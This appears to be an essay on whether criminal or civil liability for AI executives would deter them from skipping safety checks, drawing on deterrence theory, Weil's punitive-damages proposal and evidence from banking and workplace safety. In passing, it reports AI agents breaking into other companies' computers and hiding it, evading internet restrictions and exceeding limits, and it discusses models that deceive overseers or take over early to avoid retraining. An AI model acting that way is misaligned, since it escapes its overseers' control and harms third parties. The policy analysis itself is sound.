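No law threatened executives personally for carrying on, so the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic are evidence that AI companies can slow down despite competition. That evidence is limited because OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and product work (Fortune, 2026). Most of Anthropic's reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenAI released Astra in early September, less than a month after slowing it.

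The harm that prompted the pauses also didn't cancel out between rivals, because when a company's agents break into other people's computers, that company has to explain itself to customers and regulators and its rivals don't. State attorneys general were already demanding records from OpenAI. In Tan's terms, each of the two companies was responding to its own K, so their behaviour fits his model fairly well. He predicts that a limited disaster won't slow the race for long unless it changes what the players stand to gain or lose.

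Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) separates pacing within one company, which Anthropic says it has done, from pacing across the industry, which it says requires government and industry to act together in a way that others can verify. Amodei called for industry-wide pacing in September, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who suspect that government intervention would mainly protect established companies. Still, asking for a rule that binds everyone is what one would expect from an executive who wants to slow down but is afraid to do it alone.

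OpenAI's decisions in September are harder to explain as housekeeping. The Press Trust of India reported that month that the company had paused training and tool use by its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits set for it. OpenAI gave up a finished product's launch date while its rivals kept releasing. It still had private motives, since it would have been blamed for the next incident, and a company loses much less by delaying one release than by letting a rival win for good.

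The executive in the running example can't plausibly claim that a one-month delay would ruin her company. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement-learning environments for about a month, moved roughly 150 product engineers to security and related work, and stopped developing most new features. It paused some training again in August, and in November it listed on the stock market at a record valuation. But nobody has yet observed a company hold back a model that it believed would decide the race.

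## Who would be left to punish anyone after an irreversible harm?

No court could punish an executive after human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, so threatening her with prison for either gives her no extra reason to prevent it. The threat of prison for smaller disasters, which courts would survive, can still influence her. How much that helps depends on how likely those disasters are and whether the precautions against them also prevent the worst ones.

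### Death is already a threat

Suppose, as before, that skipping the safety check adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, and that prosecutors win one case in ten. Suppose also that courts survive one catastrophe in five, and that the other four kill everyone, including the executive. Skipping the check then adds 0.8 percentage points to her chance of dying and 0.02 percentage points to her chance of conviction. If she fears prison no more than death, the criminal law adds at most one-fortieth to the deterrent she already has from the risk of dying.

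The risk of her own death may be enough to deter her. Accepting a 0.8 percent chance of death for $20 million is a bad deal if she values her life at more than $2.5 billion, as somebody with $29 billion might well do. An executive who believed these numbers and cared only about herself would run the check even without a law. If she skips it, she probably thinks the risk is much smaller, and then the chance of prison also seems proportionally smaller to her.

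Fear of dying does not affect her decision if she is certain that a rival will otherwise cause the same disaster. The threat of prison still does, but a 0.02 percent chance of prison would deter her only if she dreaded it as much as losing $100 billion.

Her fear of death also doesn't account for the harm to everyone else. In Filan's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, a law professor at Touro University, illustrates this with a developer who has a one in a million chance of destroying the world and a 50 percent chance of making $100 billion. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80,000 trillion, and a one in a million chance of that is an expected loss of $80 billion. The developer's expected gain is only $50 billion, so the bet is bad for the world even if one ignores future generations.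 At the same value per life, the developer's expected loss from the risk of dying is $10.

### What the executives say about the risk

The heads of AI companies have given probabilities much higher than one in a million. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, September 9, 2026) lists Elon Musk's estimate of around a 20 percent chance of doom and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome. Amodei had earlier put the chance that AI would go "really, really badly" at about 25 percent, according to Dir.bg's *10% шанс AI да убие всички хора*, which relays a Bloomberg report.

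The subject was in the news because researcher Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of racing recklessly. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, according to Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate*. In his September 12 essay calling for a slower pace, Amodei wrote that building AI too fast was "reckless" but that not building it would deprive humanity of its benefits. He also warned that, without more work on safeguards, cooperating AI agents could perhaps seize control of the internet within six to twelve months, according to The New Indian Express' *New warnings about the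 risks of AI to humanity*.

When Fortune asked Sam Altman about a 10 percent chance of extinction from AI, he would not give a number. He said he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate, but that companies and governments should treat the risk as intolerable "whether it's 10 or eight or six", according to CNA's *OpenAI's Altman won't do IPO this year, calls AI extinction risk 'unacceptable'* (2026). Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat* reports that he said OpenAI has never taken a 10 percent risk and never would. He also said he would be happy to tell investors that a decision was "extremely against your financial interest".

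These figures vary in what they measure. Scribner notes that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, has estimated 10 to 20 percent, but says that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess. The figures also concern AI development as a whole, so a single company's next model would account for only part of the risk.

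Even so, someone who accepts a 20 percent chance of ruin for an 80 percent chance of success must think that success would be at least a quarter as good as ruin would be bad. At a 25 percent chance of ruin, it must be at least a third as good. That isn't absurd for someone who believes, as Altman does, that AI could eventually help cure every disease. But a person who has already accepted a substantial chance of death for what she hopes to build probably wouldn't be deterred by the prospect of a few years in prison.

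The threat might still persuade her to run the check. The 20 percent is the risk of the whole enterprise, and she can wait a month without giving the enterprise up. Because she thinks AI is that dangerous, she should also expect skipping the check to add more risk than an optimist would expect, which gives her more reason to fear both the disaster and prosecution. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. An executive who agrees with him has little reason to fear either the disaster or prosecution.

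### Courts that survive a harm they cannot repair

If someone used a published model to start a pandemic, most courts would probably still function, and a prosecutor could charge the executive responsible for publishing it. The threat of prosecution would work much as it does for other crimes, except that the penalty would reach its maximum long before the harm did.

Weil told Filan that insurance policies currently cover at most around $10 billion, which would pay for about 1,000 deaths at $10 million each. A million deaths would cost $10 trillion, five times Anthropic's value at its listing. Prison sentences also have a limit. If causing 1,000 deaths already carries the maximum sentence, the threat of prison gives an executive no additional reason to avoid causing a million.

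It might also be impossible to prove where a pandemic came from. Scientists and governments still disagree about whether Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory. After an AI-assisted pandemic, a prosecutor would have to find the person who started it, then show that a particular company's model had made a difference. An executive could reasonably expect that nobody would ever connect the deaths to her.

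### Companies that nobody would prosecute

Courts may also survive but be unable or unwilling to act against the company. Readers raised this concern in comments on Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), a summary of his legal proposals. One argued that a corporation that knows it can kill millions of people with AI becomes a geopolitical superpower, which may change how much it cares about national laws. Another worried that a company might take control of the future before the courts could decide an enormous case during the emergency. The criminal proceedings over Fukushima ended 14 years after the disaster, and a fast-growing AI company could become far more powerful in that time.

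A government might also need the company's help. After a serious AI accident, the developer may be the only organization that understands the model well enough to contain it. Hugging Face chose to repair the damage with OpenAI instead of suing, and a government whose payment systems had stopped might make the same choice. Weil concedes in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that private lawsuits start to break down if the state nationalizes AI companies, though he notes that most forms of regulation would too.

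In one respect, deterrence is weaker against a company becoming too powerful to prosecute than against extinction. An executive has a selfish reason to avoid extinction because it would kill her. If her company became too powerful to prosecute, she would be safe and very powerful, so neither the law nor self-interest would deter her.

### How much heavier the penalty would have to be

To deter an executive, the penalty must feel to her like a loss at least as large as her gain divided by the chance that her decision leads to punishment. If courts survive only one catastrophe in five, that chance falls to a fifth of what it would otherwise be, so the penalty must be five times as heavy.

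The table applies this to the running example. The last column assumes that two years in prison would be enough to deter the executive if courts always survived, and that the executive discounts later years at 10 percent.

| Catastrophes that courts survive | Loss needed to deter | Sentence needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| All | $20 billion | 2 years |
| One in two | $40 billion | 4½ years |
| One in three | $60 billion | 8 years |
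| One in five | $100 billion | 21 years |
| One in six | $120 billion | no sentence is long enough |

The last row follows from discounting. To someone who discounts the future at 10 percent a year, even an endless sentence is only 5.8 times as bad as a two-year one. If the first year causes most of the suffering, as in Polinsky and Shavell's example, the limit comes sooner in practice, since a sentence would have to last 86 years to be five times as bad as a two-year one.

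More frequent convictions would help as much as heavier sentences. If prosecutors won half their cases instead of one in ten, that would make up for courts surviving only one catastrophe in five. But prosecutors won no cases after Fukushima, even though the courts were working normally.

Nobody knows what share of AI catastrophes the courts would survive. Weil's summary argues that, under plausible assumptions, most of the expected harm from AI lies in scenarios where nobody could enforce a damages award. Even if that is right, courts could survive most disasters. Suppose that for every disaster that kills everyone, 99 others cost $100 billion each. Courts survive 99 percent of these disasters, so penalties need to be only about 1 percent heavier to make up for the one that goes unpunished. Yet extinction accounts for more than 99.9 percent of the harm, because it costs $80,000 trillion and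 the 99 smaller disasters cost about $10 trillion altogether.

Smaller disasters will probably come first. Scribner cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that today's systems are not capable of making humanity lose control. Scribner's article also charts the survey of 272 experts mentioned earlier, who put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5 percent if companies carry on as they are. So executives may well have reason to fear a trial, but it is less clear whether that fear would make them do anything about extinction.

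### Not knowing which disaster will come

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan accepts that liability triggered by extinction is useless, but he thinks the threat of punishment would still deter developers. A developer about to release a system faces Knightian uncertainty, meaning that she cannot attach reliable probabilities to the possible outcomes. The same misalignment might crash the financial system or end humanity, so she can't count on extinction to save her from punishment. If fear of punishment for the smaller disaster makes her get the system certified as safe, the risk of the larger one falls too.

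The uncertainty matters less here than whether the same precautions reduce both risks. Suppose a new model has a 4 percent chance of causing a survivable disaster and a 1 percent chance of causing extinction, and the executive has time for only one of two tests. The first, which checks for deception and rule-breaking in the model's ordinary work, would cut the chance of a survivable disaster to 2 percent and the chance of extinction to 0.8 percent. The second, which checks for a model that behaves well until nobody can stop it, would leave the chance of a survivable disaster at 4 percent and cut the chance of extinction to 0.2 percent.

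If the executive would otherwise run neither test, Tan is right. The fear of prison makes her choose the first test, and the risk of extinction falls by a fifth as a side effect. But the second test would have reduced that risk four times as much, and the threat gives her no reason to run it, because running it doesn't change her chance of conviction. A company that spends its safety budget to avoid prosecution might even take money away from research on hidden misalignment.

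Tan's own proposal avoids much of this problem because it would penalize the developer for releasing a system without independent certification, whether or not any harm followed. If certification required the second test, she would have to run it. His argument gives much less support to punishing her after a disaster, which is what most proposals for personal liability would do.

### Charging for a disaster that did not happen

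Weil wants courts to make companies pay for the risk of extinction in advance, since no court could do so afterward. When an AI system causes a modest harm that suggests a much worse one was possible, the court would add punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's own loss. These would cover the expected cost of the catastrophe.

His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. It has trouble recruiting volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. The drug injures 100 of them, causing each $100,000 of harm. The court finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected cost of $2 billion. Each patient receives $100,000 in compensation and $20 million in punitive damages.

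Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024) gives the general formula for one victim's punitive damages, S:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- N is the expected harm that no court could make the company pay for, here $2 billion.
- CP is this victim's own loss, here $100,000.
- CT is the total loss of all the victims who can be compensated, here $10 million.
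- EP is the elasticity for this victim's injury. It measures how far the precautions that would have prevented the injury would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. If halving the chance of the injury also halves the risk, EP is 1. If it reduces the risk by only 10 percent, EP is 0.2.
- EA is the average elasticity across all the victims' injuries.

In the simple example, every patient has the same elasticity and receives $20 million, one hundredth of the $2 billion total. Suppose instead that the system injured half the patients by deceiving them (elasticity 1) and the other half by miscalculating their doses (elasticity 0.2). The average elasticity is 0.6, so each deceived patient receives about $33 million and each of the others about $7 million. The total is still $2 billion, but more of it goes to the people whose injuries gave the better warning.

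An executive who owns 2 percent of the company would lose $40 million through her shares, twice what she gains by skipping the check. Under the formula, the company also saves little by preventing only small harms. If it halves the number of injured patients without making a catastrophe less likely, it saves $5 million in compensation but still owes $2 billion in punitive damages, which 50 people now share. If it instead halves the risk of catastrophe, it saves $1 billion.

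Juries would have to estimate N, and Weil suggests using tests of the model. For each way the model might cause a catastrophe, experts would estimate how likely it is to be capable of doing so, and how likely it is to do so if capable. Jurors would judge the risk as a reasonable person would have seen it at the time of release. Weil expects each side to bring its own experts, and he thinks jurors need only be right on average. Executives' public statements would presumably become evidence too. A lawyer could tell the jury that the defendant's chief executive had once put the risk from AI at 25 percent, even though the jury would be judging only one system. Executives might well stop giving numbers as a result.

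The law is a serious obstacle. American courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and they are reluctant to award large multiples of the victim's loss, whereas Weil's example uses a multiple of 200. No precedent bases punitive damages on harms that never happened. Weil thinks judges have the power to change these rules but probably won't, so he puts more hope in legislation. Courts have already ignored a related argument by Polinsky and Shavell that punitive damages should make up for the cases in which the wrongdoer escapes liability. In February 2026 Weil was still presenting his framework as a proposal (Harvard College, 2026).

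Even if the law allowed damages for the risk of extinction, they would soon exceed what any company could pay. At $10 million a life, a one in a million chance of extinction costs $80 billion. A company worth $2 trillion could pay in full for a chance of up to one in 40,000. If a single model carried a one in a thousand chance, a hundredth of Amodei's lower figure for AI as a whole, the damages would be $80 trillion. Losing the whole company would still be a frightening prospect, but no more so for a large risk of extinction than for a fairly small one.

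### Learning to avoid the warnings

A commenter on Weil's summary suspected that his scheme would deter only small incidents. If companies pay for every warning, they may learn to prevent the warnings without reducing the underlying danger. Weil agrees that this could happen, but answers that the formula should give heavy weight to elasticity, so that a victim receives large punitive damages only if preventing the injury would also have made a catastrophe less likely.

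Punitive damages work when there is a victim to receive them. If a company prevents every small harm, nobody can sue, and it owes nothing however dangerous its model is. In the clinical trial example, preventing the last injury saves the company $2 billion, because nobody is left to receive the punitive damages. A developer could get close to this by training its models never to misbehave in ways that people notice. Weil acknowledges the exception for companies that eliminate all compensable harm, and elasticity doesn't remove it, since it only affects how much each victim receives.

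Most companies would only manage to make warnings rarer, and the result would then depend on how juries measure CT. Weil defines CT as the compensable harm the release was expected to cause, but he also says juries can measure the harm the system has done. If one release in ten causes a $10 million accident and the rest cause no harm, CT is $1 million by the first measure and $10 million by the second.

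If juries use the actual harm, the company pays $2 billion one time in ten, so its expected payment is $200 million for a risk that costs society $2 billion. If juries use the expected harm of $1 million, the punitive damages rise to $20 billion, and the company's expected payment is the correct $2 billion. But the damages must be larger when warnings are rarer. If only one release in a thousand causes such an accident, the damages reach $2 trillion, about what Anthropic was worth when it listed.

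Weil also argues that the scheme may not need many warnings. If a statute announces the damages in advance, companies that expect a lawsuit should take precautions and may never have to pay. Each system only needs to have a high probability of producing a warning before a catastrophe, and Weil thinks a dangerous system might well do so. It might pursue a narrow goal without caring about being caught afterward, as in the clinical trial. It might also try to take over too early, to keep further training from changing its goals, and harm some people before its developers shut it down.

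The incidents of 2026 partly support him. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and tried to hide it, which is the kind of near miss he has in mind. The prospect of billions in punitive damages would have given Hugging Face a much stronger reason to sue. But Anthropic overlooked three intrusions by its own models until it reviewed its records, and a more capable model might leave less evidence.

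Filan worried about systems that are either harmless or so capable that they do terrible things and get away with it. Weil accepts that his scheme will not deter developers enough if they can be confident that their systems will give no warning, and that other policies would then be needed.

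## Has personal liability changed risk-taking in other industries?

Bankers have run safer banks when more of their own money was at stake, and factories have had fewer injuries after inspectors fined them. The evidence that prison changes executives' decisions is much thinner. In 2016 Britain made it a crime to ruin a bank through a reckless decision, but prosecutors do not appear to have charged anyone with it. Almost everything researchers have measured also concerns harms that happen somewhere every year, such as bank failures and injuries at work.

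### Bankers and their own money

The most convincing study uses a change in marital property law in nineteenth-century America. At the time, a banker who held stock in his bank could owe more than he had invested if it failed. Under the older law, a wife's property largely passed to her husband, so his creditors could take it. New laws protected her property from his creditors, but only for couples who married after the laws passed. Two equally wealthy bankers could therefore have quite different amounts to lose, depending on when they married.

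Suppose two bankers each owe $40,000 when their banks fail, and each banker and his wife together own $40,000, half of which came from her. The couple who married before the law lose everything, while the couple who married after it keep the wife's $20,000. In Shavell's terms, the law made the second banker judgment-proof for half of his debt.

Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (*For Richer, for Poorer*, 2021) studied New England banks between 1867 and 1880, using marital property laws that reduced the personal liability of newly married bankers. Banks whose managers married after such a law borrowed more relative to their capital, were slower to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were strongest for the bankers whose liability had fallen most, as one would expect if liability was the cause.

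The wedding dates weren't random, though. Men who married after a law passed were probably younger, and a banker who liked taking risks may have been keener to marry a woman whose fortune was safe from his creditors. The second possibility is harder to dismiss because, like an effect of liability, it predicts the largest differences in risk-taking where the wife had the most money.

The study is useful for the AI debate because it measures how individual managers behave as their own exposure changes. But their exposure was large compared with what their banks could lose, and they had seen other banks fail. An AI executive's fortune is tiny compared with the losses from a catastrophe, so the result applies more to moderate losses that she could pay for.

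*Choosing To Fail* (Anderson, Calomiris and Rhee, 2026) examines how bankers behaved once trouble had started. During and after the Panic of 1893, shareholders in California's state banks had unlimited liability. Shareholders in national banks had double liability, so someone holding stock with a face value of $1,000 could lose the investment and up to another $1,000. The researchers matched state bank presidents to census records to estimate how much each stood to lose.

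The usual signs of a weak bank predicted which state banks would be forced to close, but they did not explain which ones closed voluntarily. Voluntary closure depended on the president's exposure, his personal wealth and the riskiness of the local economy. Presidents who faced ruin seem to have wound up their banks in an orderly way before a forced closure. Personal exposure mattered less in national banks, where the law limited the loss.

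This is close to what one would want from an AI executive, who should stop before the disaster. But a banker could see deposits leaving and borrowers defaulting, and act on those signs. Someone deciding whether to skip a test of a model's ability to help make biological weapons has no similar signs to act on, because the test is what would produce the warning.

Anderson and colleagues also found that extended liability made credit shrink more in downturns, presumably hurting businesses that had done nothing wrong. State and national banks may also have differed in ways other than their liability rules. According to the Cato Institute, studies of double liability disagree about whether it discouraged risk. One possible explanation for the difference from the California result is that a capped loss, like a modest fine, leaves much of the temptation to take risks in place.

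### Britain's senior managers

The nearest modern equivalent is the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began in March 2016 for banks and later spread to most other financial firms. It grew out of a parliamentary report that called for a change in bank culture (Hickman, 2022, *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?*). The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms treat customers and markets, runs it with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks and insurers.

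A senior manager needs a regulator's approval to take the job, and a written statement sets out her responsibilities. The regulator can fine or ban her if the firm breaks a rule in her area and she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The written statement removes one difficulty the judges faced after Fukushima, which was working out years later who had been responsible for what. The firm must also certify every year that more junior staff who could do serious harm are fit for their jobs.

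The government originally planned to presume that the senior manager was responsible and make her prove otherwise, but it dropped that idea in October 2015 (Yonge, Howse and Harding, *New UK Regime to Strengthen Senior Management Accountability*). The regulator therefore has to prove that her steps were unreasonable. The FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report* explains that nobody could write a complete list of reasonable steps, and that managers should do what they reasonably can to prevent misconduct. This vague standard covers situations nobody foresaw, but it also gives an accused manager plenty of room to dispute the case.

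#### What the evaluations found

The main official evidence is the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). Around 95 percent of the firms it surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behavior. Reid points out in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that only 120 firms took part, less than a tenth of the roughly 1,500 involved. The firms were also answering their own regulator's questions about its own policy, which does not encourage criticism.

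UK Finance, the banks' trade association, surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 institutions and concluded that banks had become more cautious about risk, Mondaq reported. It found less evidence of a change among other staff. This fits the idea that people are more careful when they are named as responsible, but it is the industry's description of itself. The survey also can't show whether banks took fewer risks than they would have taken anyway. British banks had to hold more capital after the financial crisis, and that alone could have made managers more careful.

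Punishment under the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) has been rare. Sheen, in *SM&CR sparks just one enforcement action in nearly five years*, reported that the regime had led to 34 Financial Conduct Authority investigations and one successful enforcement action by early 2021. In 2018 the regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower, but he kept his job for another three years.

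A later case is closer to the AI executive's decision because it involved a launch without adequate assurance. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and the move went so badly that many of them could not use their accounts. Five years later the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not done enough to check that a supplier was ready. The fine was not large for a bank executive.

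A senior manager who knew these figures would not think a fine very likely. But according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *PRA Report* (2020), the PRA regards the regime mainly as a supervisory tool and accepts that cases take a long time to bring. This implies that fines are the wrong measure of the regime's effect. A supervisor who questions a manager about her written responsibilities may influence her without opening a case. If so, the regime works through frequent contact, and a similar law for AI would need supervisors who know the companies well.

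Enforcement has not become more common overall either. The FCA took action in 20 of the cases it closed in 2025/26, down from 34 the year before, according to the law firm Linklaters. These figures cover all kinds of cases, including many that had nothing to do with senior managers.

#### Loosening the rules

In July 2025 the UK government proposed simplifying the Senior Managers & Certification Regime as part of a strategy for economic growth. *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the government's response to the 58 replies it received, concludes that several of the legal requirements add administrative work without improving governance or conduct. Large firms were carrying out thousands of individual assessments a year, and several respondents called the certificate a formality, though a small minority thought it reinforced accountability below the top level.

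The government now wants to take the certification rules out of the statute and let the regulators write lighter ones. For some senior posts, firms would only have to notify the regulator, although appointees would have the same duties as before. The government and the regulators aim to halve the burden of the regime. Most of the first rule changes took effect on April 24, 2026, according to the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026). The rest of the reform needs an Act of Parliament. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) reported in July that the bill had reached its committee stage in the House of Lords and should become law by the end of the year, although a political change at Number 10 made this uncertain.

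These reforms target paperwork and leave individual accountability in place. But their timing is a warning for anyone who wants a similar regime for AI. Parliament wrote the requirements into law when confidence in regulators was low after a crisis, and ten years later the government was removing many of them to help growth. A law meant to prevent a catastrophe that may not come for decades would have to survive many such reviews without a recent disaster to justify its cost.

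### The crime of ruining a bank

The regime also came with a prison sentence. Section 36 of the *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013* applies to senior managers of banks, building societies and the investment firms that the PRA regulates. To convict one of them, a prosecutor has to prove that:

- she took or agreed to a decision about how the business should be run, or failed to take steps she could have taken to stop it
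- she knew at the time that the decision might cause the institution to fail
- her conduct fell far below what one could reasonably expect of someone in her position
- the decision did cause the failure.

The offense carries a maximum sentence of seven years. Doyle, a barrister, wrote in *The Reckless Senior Banker* that it remained to be seen whether the law would hold reckless bankers to account. *Jail bankers for failure?* (2016), a City AM opinion piece published the day the offense took effect, called it an "unworkable paper tiger".

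The lack of prosecutions doesn't show whether the threat made bankers more careful. The offence applies only when a bank fails, and few British banks have failed since 2016. The best-known failure was Silicon Valley Bank's British arm in 2023, which got into trouble because its American parent collapsed. The offence could go unused for decades, whatever its effect on bankers.

Section 36 is a result offense, so a manager whose reckless decision turns out well has committed no crime under it. This is its main weakness as a model for AI, because an executive who skips a safety check will nearly always avoid causing a disaster.

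The awareness requirement gives managers a reason to avoid finding out about problems. A document on the FCA's website quotes the director of the Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes complex fraud, as saying that the chain of incriminating e-mails stops somewhere in middle management. Staff may be shielding their bosses, or the bosses may not know. Either way, investigators rarely get proof of what top managers knew, so a law that requires it will mostly catch people who carelessly write incriminating e-mails.

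### Certainty and severity

In 2014 the criminologist Sally Simpson and colleagues published a Campbell Collaboration systematic review of research on deterring corporate crime. They grouped the studies by type of state action, such as passing a law, punishing offenders, or regulating and inspecting companies. New laws and punishments had weak or inconsistent effects when used alone. Studies of several measures used together more consistently found less offending, by both individuals and companies. A 2016 article by members of the same team reached much the same conclusion.

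The underlying studies are weak, and few were experiments. Stricter enforcement also uncovers more crime, so recorded offenses can rise while actual offenses fall. And when a study finds that inspections, fines and prosecutions together had an effect, it can't show how much the fear of prison contributed. So the review gives little support for adding prison terms to an AI law without other changes, although it doesn't show that prison terms would be useless.

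Nagin found that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of punishment. There is less evidence that a higher chance of conviction or imprisonment after an arrest adds much deterrence, a limit that people who quote the finding often miss. Making long sentences longer also has little deterrent effect.

Executives may respond to the threat of punishment differently from burglars, because they have lawyers who tell them the maximum sentence, they plan months ahead, and they have more to lose. In 1996 Raymond Paternoster and Sally Simpson gave MBA students and executives invented business situations and asked how likely they would be to break the law. The threat of punishment made almost no difference to people who thought the act was seriously wrong, but people with weaker moral objections took it into account. These were imaginary cases, and the temptations of running a company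 may be much stronger. Still, the results suggest that threats are useful for people who lack strong moral objections. An AI executive who believes that releasing early will save lives may feel no moral objection to skipping a check, so only the threat of punishment would be left to deter them.

This research is also hard to apply to AI. More investigators can directly raise a burglar's chance of punishment, but if the law punishes an executive only after a disaster, investigators can affect only what happens after it.

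### Inspections and injuries

Workplace safety has better data, because injuries are common and employers have to record them. In a 2012 article in *Science*, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 dangerous workplaces that California's safety regulator had chosen at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4 percent more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries by 26 percent more, with no detectable loss of jobs.

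Because the choice was random, the inspections almost certainly caused the improvement. It is less clear how much of it came from frightening employers and how much from pointing out hazards such as unguarded machines. Amelia Haviland and colleagues came closer to separating the two effects in a study of Pennsylvania manufacturers between 1998 and 2005. In the two years after an inspection that ended in a penalty, injuries fell by 19 to 24 percent a year on average. Inspections without a penalty had no such effect, and neither did penalties at plants with fewer than 20 or more than 250 employees.

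The penalized plants may have improved more because they had more hazards to fix. Still, a 2016 systematic review led by Emile Tompa also found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries, and moderate evidence that inspections without them do not. American safety fines were usually small at the time, often a few thousand dollars for a serious violation. So modest penalties seem to work if regulators actually impose them and do so promptly.

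Other employers also pay attention when one is fined. Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) studied the effect of the US safety regulator's decision to announce large fines in press releases. He estimated that one press release led to as much improvement at nearby workplaces in the same industry as 210 inspections. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, and everyone at the top of one would hear immediately about a penalty imposed on another.

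All these penalties fell on companies. None of the three studies isolates the effect of fining or imprisoning a manager, so they are only indirect evidence on whether threatening AI executives would work. Factory inspectors also know what a dangerous machine looks like, while an AI inspector could tell that a developer had skipped a test but might not recognize a dangerous model that had passed one. The lack of any effect at large plants is another reason to doubt that penalties would deter AI companies worth trillions.

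### When a threat makes people look less hard

Penalties can make an organization worse at finding its own mistakes. Hamdani and Klement (2008), in *Corporate Crime and Deterrence*, show this for punishments that can happen only once, such as a conviction that destroys the company. Their example is the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which went out of business after a court convicted it in 2002 of destroying documents about its client Enron. In the United States, 28,000 people lost their jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, too late to save the firm.

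A smaller penalty for each violation can deter a company better than the threat of destruction. Suppose a company worth $1 billion expects ten violations a year and could cut them to three with a $100 million monitoring program. If the first violation destroys the company, monitoring lowers the chance of destruction only from almost 100 percent to about 95 percent. That reduction is worth $50 million, so the company doesn't monitor. If each violation instead brought a $20 million fine, monitoring would save $140 million in fines, so the company would have a reason to do it.

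This result reverses if monitoring can nearly eliminate violations. Monitoring that cut them from ten a year to one every two years would lower the chance of destruction to about 39 percent and be worth around $600 million. Hamdani and Klement therefore expect harsh penalties to fail mainly in decentralized organizations, where wrongdoers are hard to identify and some misconduct will happen anyway. A developer that runs thousands of AI agents looks like such an organization. If it expects at least one of them to break into something, the "corporate death penalty" in the Sanders and Casar bill would give it little reason to monitor the rest, at least if an isolated breach could trigger the penalty.

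Hamdani and Klement write about companies, but a long prison sentence is also hard to impose twice. An executive who expects to go to prison after her system's first attack, however careful she was, gains little by preventing the second. This is another argument against the version of Leopold's proposal that ignores precautions. The paper is theoretical and has no data on how often companies give up on monitoring.

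A company may also monitor itself too little if the information it gathers makes its own punishment more likely. *Corporate Criminal Law and Organization Incentives* (Garoupa, 2000) describes this problem, which the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen identified. Suppose a developer has ten breaches a year, the authorities discover one in five, and the fine for each is $10 million. Its expected fines are $20 million. If it reviews its records carefully, it prevents four breaches, but the authorities learn about 60 percent of the remaining six, and its expected fines rise to $36 million.

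Anthropic did a search of this kind when it reviewed its own records after the Hugging Face breach, but no automatic fine followed. Arlen proposes reducing the penalty for companies that monitor and report. If the fine in the example fell to $3 million for a developer that reviewed its records, the developer would expect to pay about $11 million and would have a reason to look. Garoupa adds that strict liability without such discounts may still be the better rule when information is costly to gather.

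His model also shows how penalizing a manager can weaken her employer's power to discipline her. If the state takes everything she owns after a violation, the company has nothing left to threaten her with. The best fine in his model is therefore less than her total wealth.

### Whether people still report mistakes

Aviation has gone furthest in protecting people who report their own errors. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended license. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. In 2001 Denmark also began to protect air traffic controllers who reported incidents. By one account from Danish air traffic control, reports rose from about 15 a year to about 980.

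Controllers had clearly been leaving incidents unreported. But more reports help only if someone reads them and fixes what is wrong, and the Danish figures don't show how many accidents the change prevented.

The argument over personal liability has been more bitter in medicine. In 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Nashville, gave a patient a paralyzing drug instead of a sedative, and the patient died. She reported her mistake promptly. A jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide in 2022, and the judge sentenced her to three years of probation. Nursing organizations warned that other nurses would hide their errors. That is plausible but hard to check, because nobody can count unfiled reports. Prosecutors argued that Vaught had ignored several warnings, and a bereaved family may not see why a fatal mistake in a hospital should be treated differently from one on the road.

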